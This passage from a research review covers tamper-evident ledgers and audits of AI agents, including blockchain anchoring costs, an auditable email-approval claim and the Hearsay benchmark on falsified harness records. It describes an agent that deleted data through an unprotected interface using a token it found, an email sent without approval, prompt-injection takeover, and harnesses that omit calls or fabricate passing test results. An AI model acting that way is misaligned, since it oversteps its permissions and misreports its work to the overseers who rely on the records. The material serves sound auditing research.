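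One entry in every hundred is slower than these medians because it closes an epoch. Building the Merkle tree takes about 4 milliseconds, and preparing and signing the blockchain transaction brings the total pause to about 30 milliseconds. That doesn't include sending the transaction, which a real system would do in the background.

*AuditWeave* (2026), another hash-chained recorder, handled about 44,600 entries a second, or about 22 microseconds each. This took 93 times as long as recording without protection, but the unprotected version only added items to a list in memory. Both recorders are fast enough for agents, since a call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

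### Which changes each layer exposes

For the tampering tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a ledger of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Eight were spread through the ledger and the other two were its last two entries. The table gives the share of attacks that the checking program detected.

| Attack | No hash chain | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
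| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 per cent detection rate means nine positions out of ten, since a bare chain misses only a change to the last entry, whose hash is not stored in a later one. If an attacker picked one of the 10,000 entries at random, the rate would be 99.99 per cent, but an attacker has good reason to pick the last entry, because it records what they have just done.

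The Merkle tree fixes this gap because the recorder commits to the hash of every entry in an epoch, including the last one, when it closes the epoch. The test ledger was exactly 100 epochs long, which is the most favourable case because no epoch was left open. A running ledger may have up to 99 recent entries in an open epoch. No Merkle root covers those entries yet, so the newest one has no more protection than in a bare chain.

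The test attacks also did not alter the surrounding evidence. The 100 per cent in the Merkle column depends on the attacker being unable to change the sealed roots, because an operator with the keys could recompute them along with the chain.

Merkle trees don't help against forks, since each version of the history is internally consistent. In the tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored the original history, recorded a second one separately and compared its epoch roots with the anchors. The roots differed at all ten fork positions.

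Anchoring was the only layer tested that could expose a fork, but the tests included no non-blockchain alternative. Anchoring works only if all readers check the same anchors. An operator could publish two series of roots from different blockchain accounts and direct different readers to each, so readers must know beforehand which account belongs to the agent.

### Searching the ledger after an incident

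Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether the eight fields help investigators find relevant entries. They planted failures in three invented incidents, ran searches on them, and measured precision, the share of results that were relevant.

In one incident, hidden instructions in a document took over the agent. To find the relevant safety check, investigators searched the plain log for words such as "guardrail" and got 79 entries, one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.013. A query on the policy field for the exact rule returned only the relevant entry. To find out whether another agent had delegated the destructive action, they ran a text search that returned all 13 delegations, a precision of 0.077, while the field that points to the parent entry identified the right one. In another incident, where an agent confused a production system with a test system, the text search returned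 two entries and the field query returned one.

The plain log was a weak baseline. Few companies would investigate an incident with only a text search, and commercial tracing tools for agents already record which step led to which. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the queries themselves, that the failures were simulated, and that part of the improvement comes from the search software. None of the improvement comes from cryptography. Searching an ordinary database with the same fields would return the same entries, although its operator could edit them.

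The remaining incident was a dispute between two organisations. All five versions of the recorder contained the answer, but an outsider needed anchoring to check it without trusting either party's keys or servers.

### Fees and the window for rewriting

Transaction fees on Ethereum, the intended blockchain for the recorder's anchors, depend on gas, a measure of the computation each transaction needs. The price of a unit of gas varies and is quoted in gwei, billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to Base Sepolia, a test network where transactions are free, and calculated the fees from the measured average of 91,800 gas per anchor.

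With 100 entries per epoch, 100,000 entries need 1,000 anchors, which use 91.8 million gas. At 30 gwei per unit of gas, this costs 2.754 ether, or $6,885 at $2,500 per ether. On a rollup, a cheaper network that bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum, the cost falls to 0.000918 ether, or $2.30, at an assumed gas price of 0.01 gwei.

The gas price of 30 gwei was out of date by the time the prototype appeared. According to *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), gas averaged about 0.5 gwei in April 2026, with ether at roughly $2,350. At those prices, the $6,885 would be about $108, or 11 cents per anchor.

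Operators can save money by anchoring less often, but this leaves a longer stretch of recent history that an intruder or the operator could rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this stretch the compromise window and calculate it by multiplying the number of entries per epoch by the average time between entries. The table assumes one action per second and gives the fees for 100,000 entries.

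| Entries per epoch | Compromise window | Rollup | Ethereum at 30 gwei | Ethereum at April 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 | $1,079 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 | $108 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 | $11 |

Real agents work in bursts. An agent that acts once a minute takes 100 minutes to fill an epoch of 100 entries, and one that stops after entry 60 leaves those entries unanchored until it resumes. An operator could avoid this by closing the epoch early after any dangerous action, such as a deletion or a payment. Each extra anchor costs about a quarter of a cent on the rollup.

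### When a blockchain is worth using

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare their approach with four others. The comparison rests on argument, since they measured only their own.

| Option | Whom or what a reader must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Cost per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable, as only the operator can verify | None |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible |
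| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Medium |

A signed digest is a signed checkpoint, like the one the supplier held in the misdirected payment case. It works well when the people who might later complain are few and known, because they can then compare their copies.

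A timestamping authority is easy to add to an existing log, and Sharif recommends one for agents that need a higher level of trust. But the authority signs whatever hash it receives and doesn't check whether one ledger extends another, so an operator with two versions of a ledger could get valid timestamps for both.

The table is least fair to transparency logs, because their readers no longer have to rely on the log's operator alone. They can require witnesses' signatures, in the format that *tlog cosignature* specifies. Valsorda notes that readers of these newer logs check real inclusion proofs and have stronger protection against forks than Certificate Transparency gives. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a version in which the operator keeps the log and sends witnesses only small signed checkpoints. Adoption is uneven, though. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced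 a new version of a large public log for software signatures, still listed witnesses as a future feature.

With fees this low, the main drawbacks of a blockchain are that the operator has to protect another signing key and deal with congestion and outages, and that the public can tell from the timing of the anchors how busy the agent is. These drawbacks are worth accepting when the parties can't agree on any log or set of witnesses, or when the operator can't know in advance who will need the evidence. A company whose agent deals with a few regular suppliers has neither problem, so signed checkpoints would serve it about as well as a blockchain.

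### What never reaches the ledger

An anchor preserves only a fingerprint. If the operator loses the entries and has no other copy, the blockchain still shows that a ledger existed, but nobody can recover its contents. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and its actions remain unanchored until the connection returns. An operator could also delay the anchors to gain time to rewrite the ledger, and outsiders would notice only if somebody was watching for gaps.

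To give people a reason to watch, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators deposit money on the blockchain and that anyone who proves fraud could claim it. This could work for a fork, because the two conflicting roots are the proof. It would not help with an action that the operator never recorded, because the ledger would contain no evidence of it.

The design explicitly does not aim for completeness. A missing epoch leaves a broken pointer between two anchors, but an action that never entered the chain, or that bypassed the gateway where the recorder sits, leaves no such break. Running the gateway on attested hardware, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave to future work, would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

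The PocketOS agent took this kind of side route. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent found a token on disk and sent its command directly to an older interface without that protection. A recorder attached only to the company's approved database tools would have had no entry for the deletion. One attached to the agent's command line would have recorded the deletion command, because the agent wrote it out in full. If the agent had put the same request into a script, the entry might have shown only that it ran a script.

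Comparing the ledger with a service's own records would expose such gaps. *Mandato* includes a plan to measure the share of calls reaching the service that also have a ledger entry, while testers restart the recorder or cut off its permission checks. The target is 100 per cent. These tests cover crashes, but an agent that reaches the service by another route would need a separate test. The service's records may also not show who acted. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a person's command line or an automated script. Railway could therefore confirm the deletion and the token, but the request did not identify its sender as an AI agent.

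## One claim about external email, checked against the records

Companies that run AI agents often promise that a person approves the risky steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems with an approval step, most of which request approval for single commands or calls. The Agent Flight Recorder has a field for such approvals. But checking a promise about every action also requires a complete record, which the recorder is not designed to provide.

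*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) works through one such promise. A firm's agent summarises the documents in a case folder and emails them to people, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues invented the firm and its records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example shows how to reason from records but not how often real agents break such promises.

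### Rewriting the claim

Nobody can check the firm's statement because it doesn't specify which emails count, what period it covers, or what counts as approval. The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't settle which records would answer those questions. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence and the auditor can obtain the records it names. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this standard. They adapted the standard from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available.

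| Element | The firm's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
| Actions and period | Everything with an attachment that the agent emailed to outside addresses during March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorization server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
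| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one violation; supported if they capture every email in scope and each one complied; otherwise undecidable |

A grant is a permission that the authorization server issues as a signed token. This server is separate from the agent and also signs people in. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve them all at once.

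The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it covers only emails with attachments. It would still be true if an agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email. A client who had read only the firm's public statement would probably expect the claim to cover that case too.

The undecidable verdict has a precedent in work on hospital records. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) treated each fact in an incomplete log as true, false or unknown. They applied this method to the 84 clauses of a US health privacy rule that govern the sending of patient data, and estimated that a computer could check every condition in 17 of them. Other clauses depend on questions that a person has to judge, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Zhao and colleagues add that an auditor who returns "undecidable"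 must name the missing record, so that the operator knows what to keep next time.

### The configuration, and one email that complied

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, even though the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. This is a useful warning about what the agent could do, but the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim is true.

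The auditor then gets all three logs for an email labelled tx-19. On 4 March at 10:02:11, the authorization server logged that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment hash. The agent logged the email three seconds later and cited that grant, and the gateway logged the delivery a second after that. The recipient and the hash match in all three logs. The gateway computed its hash from the file it delivered, so if the agent had swapped the attachment after the approval, the hashes would not match.

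This email met P-7, but the claim about March is still not supported, because the auditor would have to match every other delivery the same way.

### A confirmation without a grant

On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log entry for the email, tx-23, lists no grant but includes a confirmation, which someone using Alvarez's account gave in the agent's chat interface. The gateway logged the delivery, with a matching hash. The grant log is complete for the period when a grant covering the email could have been issued, and it contains no such grant. The email therefore broke P-7, which contradicts the March claim even if every other email complied.

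The confirmation doesn't count because the agent's own software recorded it. A faulty or compromised agent could log a click that nobody made, or show Alvarez one document and send another. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write in the draft internet standard *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie each confirmation to a grant from the authorization server, which could, for example, send a request to the user's phone.

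P-7 is stricter than the draft because its grants must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. If a grant only allowed the agent to "send email", the agent could choose the recipient after a person had approved the grant. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another way to prevent this, in which the system saves the call's full parameters when it asks for approval and later runs the call from that copy. An auditor would still need someone other than the audited party to record which copy the person approved.

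According to Zhao and colleagues, the September 2026 version of the draft standard requires seven fields in every audit record. They include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A firm that logged only those seven fields could not show that it had followed P-7.

### A lost log and a fourth email

For another email, tx-31, the agent's entry cites no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries about the same email across the three logs. A storage migration also destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. As with tx-23, the auditor finds no grant, but this time the grant may have been in the destroyed log. The auditor therefore cannot decide whether this email complied, and reporting a violation would be an error. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the email scenario, proves a general version of this. If a field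 that a policy needs is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.

A dishonest operator could exploit this, since losing the right log can turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss as a separate failing, and they leave open whether silence should ever count as a violation. A customer could settle that in advance by making an undecidable result a breach of contract.

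In the last situation, the agent log is signed and hash-chained, and every check on it passes. It contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The valid chain doesn't rule out a missing entry, and nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint that would show whether someone removed one.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it, because people at the firm use the same account, in which case the claim wouldn't cover it. No grant matches the email, but the auditor can't call it a violation without knowing who sent it, so it is undecidable too. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have settled the question.

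### Why the agent's log alone cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that better cryptography would not have helped. They assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its log but never invents them. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The proof compares two possible versions of what happened in March.

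1. In one history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs both. The claim is true.
2. In the other, it also sends email c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log contains a and b in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

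The agent's software computes the signatures, hashes and checkpoints from the logged entries, so these are also the same in both histories. They protect the integrity of a and b but carry no information about c. Even a firm whose agent complied all month therefore can't prove it with the agent's log, however well the firm protects that log.

The argument extends to any set of records that a violating email could leave unchanged. If the agent could reach a webmail site without passing through the gateway, it could send c that way and the gateway's log would stay the same. The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent records them, or if the grant log omits the recipient, the month's records could be the same whether or not anybody approved the recipients.

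To support the March claim, the firm would need a gateway that the agent cannot bypass, a complete delivery log that identifies the sender, and a matching grant for each of the agent's deliveries.

### What one exception has to rest on

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. The email to the press address is enough if the auditor can establish that the agent sent it and that no grant covered it, even if most of the agent log is missing.

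Showing that no grant existed requires a complete grant log, possibly covering more than March. P-7 allows approval in advance, so a grant from February could cover an email in March if it was still valid. If the storage migration had destroyed the records for an hour in which Alvarez could have approved such a grant, tx-23 would also be undecidable.

The evidence that the agent sent tx-23 comes partly from the agent's own log, because the gateway shows only the shared account. Without the agent's log entry, the auditor would have had one more unexplained email and could not have decided whether the claim was true. This gives the firm an incentive to log less, which identifying the sender at the gateway would remove. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, as a browser refuses an unlogged certificate. That check would have stopped tx-23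 from leaving the firm.

### How far the assumptions hold

The proofs depend on independent writers keeping accurate records that the audited party cannot alter. Here, all three writers belong to the same firm. Its identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log, and both presumably answer to the same management. If somebody added a backdated grant for tx-23 before the export, the email would appear to comply.

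Zhao and colleagues recommend that an outside party hold a checkpoint of the agent log. The grant log needs one at least as much, because a checkpoint from the evening of 6 March would expose a grant added later. Such tampering is plausible. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

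Records from the receiving end, such as the service-signed receipts in *Notarized Agents*, would be more independent of the firm. But the agent's owner can't tell whether the operator of the public log has withheld some receipts. The owner can download the whole log and search it, or arrange for services to submit their receipts to several logs.

The other assumption, that the audited party never invents an action, is also doubtful. Dai and colleagues introduced both invented entries and omissions in their experiments, and a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged neither. Dropping the assumption would not make the agent log sufficient, since even more histories would then fit the same entries. But it would weaken findings of contradiction, because a colleague who could write to the agent's log could send an email from the shared account and blame the agent for it. An auditor who takes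 that possibility seriously would need better evidence of who sent the email before declaring the claim contradicted.

### What the approver understood, and who is responsible

The grant for tx-19 shows that Alvarez's account approved a recipient and a hash. Even if Alvarez was the person using the account, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the grant doesn't show that Alvarez had opened the attachment or understood what was in it.

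*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand what they approve. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 57.1% |
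| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 67.9% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| The same facts, linked to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% |

The volunteers were unpaid and the analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures may not apply to employees handling their own files. The advantage of the linked version over the plain log is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference in unsafe approvals includes zero. But P-7 requires only that a grant name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and volunteers who saw the exact arguments still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. In one of the study's examples, the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from data the user had said not to send. An informed approver would refuse, but if a person approved the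 email anyway, it would meet P-7.

Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval by arguing that people who have to confirm every action may start to do so automatically. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that people understand a batch any better.

The records also don't settle who is legally responsible for tx-23. P-7 is the firm's own policy, and breaking it isn't necessarily against the law. Alvarez may have confirmed the email, but somebody else let the agent write to any domain, and the firm chose to use an interface whose confirmations did not create grants. The logs can help a court establish who did what, but the court would also need to know what the firm had told Alvarez about the button before deciding who was liable.

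## The Hearsay experiments on who writes the record

Dai and colleagues tested how often real software keeps false records and whether readers would notice, which Zhao and colleagues' invented example could not show. Their tests used coding agents that had to repair faulty programs. They named their benchmark Hearsay, after the legal rule that stops a party from proving its case with its own statements made outside court. The harness is in the position of that party because it usually writes the only record of a run.

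### What sixteen frameworks record

Dai and colleagues began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the published programs that supply a harness. The sixteen included OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several research projects, four of them nearly dormant. The team left out Anthropic's Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

None of the sixteen frameworks met the standard, which was to keep a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework's own software had not written. A hash chain that the harness computes over its own record would not be enough. Three frameworks (cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) partly met it because they keep an append-only log meant for audits, but a reader has to trust the software that wrote the log. The other thirteen have no such log. Fourteen of the sixteen either keep no durable record of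 a session or keep one that they rewrite or delete in normal operation.

The language model Claude Sonnet 5 read and scored each code base three times for each property. It was not told what answer Dai and colleagues expected, and it had to cite a real file and line for every score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, repeated the audit and also found no framework that qualified. Two human annotators re-judged only 33 scores, on other properties, and agreed with 26, just under the 80 per cent minimum that Dai and colleagues had set. The result therefore rests almost entirely on two models' reading of the code, though the code is public, so anyone can point out a mechanism they missed.

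### False entries under a valid hash chain

To test entries that are false from the start, Dai and colleagues modified aider, a coding tool that appends each of the model's replies to a chat history. They wrapped their own code around the one function that appends the replies. In 14 runs, the modified aider left the model's first reply out of the history. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, claiming that the whole test suite had been rerun and every test had passed.

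A hash chain over aider's record verified in all 28 runs, as Zhao and colleagues' proof would predict for the missing replies.

Dai and colleagues also asked two models outright whether each record was a faithful account of its run.

| Records called unfaithful | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Honest records | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| First reply missing | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False paragraph added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

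Neither model could tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude did recognise the false paragraph, probably because it described a test run for which the record contained no output, but only when asked about honesty. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

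Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with the harness. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared its saved records with the model's actual messages. The records were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent (9 per cent), and the missing calls came from 19 of the 28 runs.

In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't allow. In 14 it had included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained. SWE-agent reported the rejected calls to the model so that it could try again, but saved neither the calls nor the error messages.

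A ledger of completed actions could leave out rejected calls, because they change nothing outside the agent. But an investigator may need to know whether an agent tried something forbidden, and this record would not show the attempt. A recorder that filled the Agent Flight Recorder's intent field from SWE-agent's saved record would also miss rejected calls, although the field is meant to hold them.

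Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with the outside evidence and judged 33 of them misleading. These 33 omitted something the model had produced or attributed the harness's own text to the model. Most of the other differences between the records and the evidence were harmless bookkeeping. The SWE-agent harness wrote 31 of the misleading records and aider wrote the other two, but other harnesses may do better or worse.

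Other work describes similar gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a background logger can lose its last entries in a crash, and recommends recording missing events as failures so that the gap stays visible. A record can also mislead by including a call that never ran. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never run a command the model requested, or may return only part of the terminal's output to the model.

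### The benchmark and its readers

The main experiments used five harnesses. Three of them, aider, cline and opencode, normally run with a person present, while SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent run unattended. Each harness attempted fourteen repair tasks twice, with a seven-minute limit per run.

Eight of the tasks use invented data to recreate failures from real production systems, and the other six are real bugs in open-source Python projects. In one of the recreated failures, a "dry run" option that should only simulate a change actually makes it. In another, a program reports success for work it never did. The open-source bugs were taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by a fixed rule so that nobody could pick convenient ones.

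The agents in the 140 primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5. Dai and colleagues then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the records. Each model received a run's record and two files that the benchmark itself had written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. It had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and quote passages in support.

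A script then searched for each quotation in the files and labelled it by author. In one mini-SWE-agent record, a tool result shows that a test file is unchanged, and the model restates this in its next message as "All checks pass". Dai and colleagues call a quotation from the tool result "corroborated", because it doesn't depend on the agent's word, and one from the model's message "narration". Five people labelled a sample of 100 quotations and agreed with the script on 82. In ten of the 18 disagreements, the people couldn't find the passage. In seven of the other eight, they gave the quotation less credit than the script had.

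The label "corroborated" still overstates the evidence, because the harness saved the tool result and could have changed it. The last row of the table therefore counts only quotations from the two files that the benchmark wrote.

| 140 primary runs | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Named the fault from the record and the two files | 91% | 74% | 81% |
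| Quotations the reader called corroborated | 86.7% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Quotations the script found corroborated | 68.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Quotations written outside the harness | 21.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% |

A harness's record is useful for diagnosis. Claude named the fault just as often when it had the record but not the two outside files, and in only 64 per cent of runs when it had those files but not the record. The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Gemini called almost all its quotations corroborated, although more than half were the agent's own words or passages that the script couldn't match to the source.

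The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two files were the only outside material a reader could quote. GPT-5.5 left shorter records, so the files made up more of the quotable text, and Claude's share rose to 29 per cent. But Claude's overstatement also grew on those runs, from 18 to 30 percentage points.

The rates for naming the fault depend on which models mark the answers. Three models checked each answer against a key, and the table counts an answer as correct if at least two of them accepted it. Using only the strictest model's marks would have given rates of 72, 49 and 59 per cent. Claude may also have had an advantage in reading runs that it had driven. It named the fault in 83 per cent of the runs driven by DeepSeek and 88 per cent of those driven by GPT-5.5.

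Five people read one record for each of the fourteen tasks. A majority named the fault in 11 tasks, but only 41 of the 70 individual answers were right.

Identifying the fault was easier than reconstructing the run. The models typically listed between a third and two fifths of the agent's actions on the relevant files, though they rarely listed any that hadn't happened. In a dispute over whether an agent changed a particular file, a reader who had correctly explained the bug might still have missed the change.

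### How many alterations readers noticed

Dai and colleagues next made 115 altered copies of records from the primary runs. A script removed an entry from 46 of them, rewrote one in 28 and added an invented one to 41. Early versions of the script left obvious signs, such as duplicated timestamps, so the researchers kept improving it until Claude, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek later picked it 60.9 per cent of the time, so some signs remained.

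The readers then saw one copy at a time and had to say whether somebody had altered it. Twenty volunteers did the same, and the table gives the majority of three verdicts on each copy. The last three columns break down the detection rate by type of alteration.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Removed entries | Rewritten entries | Invented entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
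| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged more than four in ten clean copies. Some of these false alarms came from placeholders that the benchmark had substituted for repeated text. On SWE-agent's records, which were full of these placeholders, Gemini flagged 18 of 20 clean copies. DeepSeek flagged copies with a removed entry about as often as clean ones, so it was practically unable to detect omissions.

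An auditor would usually expect most records to be honest, which makes false alarms matter more. If somebody had altered 100 out of 1,000 records, then at the rates in the table, Claude would flag 49 of the altered records and 47 of the honest ones. Gemini would flag 85 altered records and 375 honest ones, and the auditor would have to investigate all 460.

### A second account of the same run

A harness can falsify its own record, but it has to call the model and act on its surroundings to do its job. Dai and colleagues put a second recorder, which the harness doesn't control, at both of these points.

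All traffic to and from the model passes through a proxy, which copies every request and reply. The proxy also copies most tool results, because the harness normally sends them back to the model so that it can choose the next step. The environment, an isolated system in which the agent works, logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Later experiments also logged each program's exit code, the number it returns when it ends, where zero means success.

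The second writer stores all this in a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest hash. Another small program copies the harness's own record while the harness is writing it, so any later edit shows up as a difference from the copy.

A script then compares the harness's record with the ledger. It splits the record into units, each of which is a message from the model, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool result as the harness sent it to the model. It looks for matching text in both directions:

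1. If the ledger contains a unit that the record lacks, the harness left something out. Dai and colleagues call this search the query.
2. If the record contains a unit that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or rewrote something. They call this search the reverse check.

In the aider runs with the added paragraph, the ledger contained the model's real reply but not the added paragraph, so the reverse check flagged the claim that all tests had passed. In the runs with the missing reply, the reverse check found nothing wrong because everything left in the record was genuine. The query caught the omission because the reply was still in the ledger.

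Because the script matches text, nobody has to judge whether an account sounds plausible. But each harness stores its record differently and needs its own rule for splitting it, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines. The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the second writer keeps each version.

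Earlier software had watched agents from these two positions. *AgentSight* (2025) intercepts an agent's encrypted traffic and its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the system's core. *AgentLoupe* (2026) also numbers each new prompt and attaches that number to the programs, files and network connections that result, so a reader can trace an action back to its prompt. Dai and colleagues add the comparison with the harness's own record.

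### Four tests of the comparison

Each test came closer to an auditor's situation than the one before.

| Test | Falsehoods found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes falsely as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the primary runs | 98 of 115 | No independent figure, as the checks could use the clean originals |
| Altered copies from DeepSeek's runs, read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all of them |
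| Altered copies from GPT-5.5's runs, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Catching 98 of the 115 altered copies is the weakest evidence for the method. Dai and colleagues wrote the rules while looking at these same records, and the checks could compare each altered copy with its original, which an auditor wouldn't have. Fifteen of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's records, where only the query ran.

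The next test applied the checks, one copy at a time, to records from DeepSeek's runs, which had not been used to write the splitting rules. The checks found 43 of 44 removed entries, all 28 rewritten ones and 38 of 43 invented ones. Of the five invented entries they missed, three were copies of text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the record that the rules don't read.

The false-alarm rate for this test isn't a clean measurement, because some honest entries have no counterpart in the ledger and the reverse check needs a list of exemptions for them. For example, if a run ends right after a tool call, the harness saves the result but never sends it to the model, so the proxy has no copy.

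Dai and colleagues named three exemptions before they read these records. With those alone, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, mostly for this kind of final result, which they had exempted for only one harness. After they extended that exemption to two more harnesses and made other additions, the check flagged only 1. The additions are reasonable because they depend on an entry's position in the record's structure, not on its wording. But someone who writes exemptions after seeing the false alarms can always remove most of them, so the lower figure doesn't predict how the check would perform on new records.

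The GPT-5.5 runs avoided this problem because Dai and colleagues committed the rules and exemptions to their code repository before the first run and changed nothing afterwards. The checks found all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 rewritten ones and 29 of 30 removed ones. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query flagged 15 of them, all written by SWE-agent, because of the genuine omissions described earlier.

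A reverse check that rarely flagged anything would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records from this test and the previous one with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199.

They later ran cline and opencode under the same fixed rules. The reverse check flagged none of 56 clean records, and the two checks together found 52 of 56 alterations. The 52 includes a correction made after the fact, because the planned scoring script couldn't read opencode's database export properly and would have credited the query with only three of opencode's eight removed entries instead of all eight.

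Dai and colleagues also tested the checks by having a model that knew the rules try to get false entries past them, and they fixed the one weakness this exposed.

The comparison is invalid if the harness can write to the ledger or reach the model without going through the proxy. Nothing prevented this in the primary runs, and Dai and colleagues assumed that it didn't happen. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they gave the two recorders separate database accounts and limited the harness's network access to the proxy. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

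### A harness that lies to the model as well

In all these tests, the model received accurate information and only the record was false. A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. The proxy would then copy the lie into the ledger, and the two accounts would agree.

Dai and colleagues built such a harness by adding code to mini-SWE-agent. When the task's test failed, the code replaced the test's output with a passing result and its exit code with zero before either reached the model or the record. They ran the harness 14 times, and 11 of those runs had a failing result to replace.

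The environment side exposed all 11 lies because it had logged the test program's real exit code, which didn't match the passing result in the record. The same comparison raised no alarm on 14 ordinary runs. A second writer that logged only model traffic would have missed all 11 lies.

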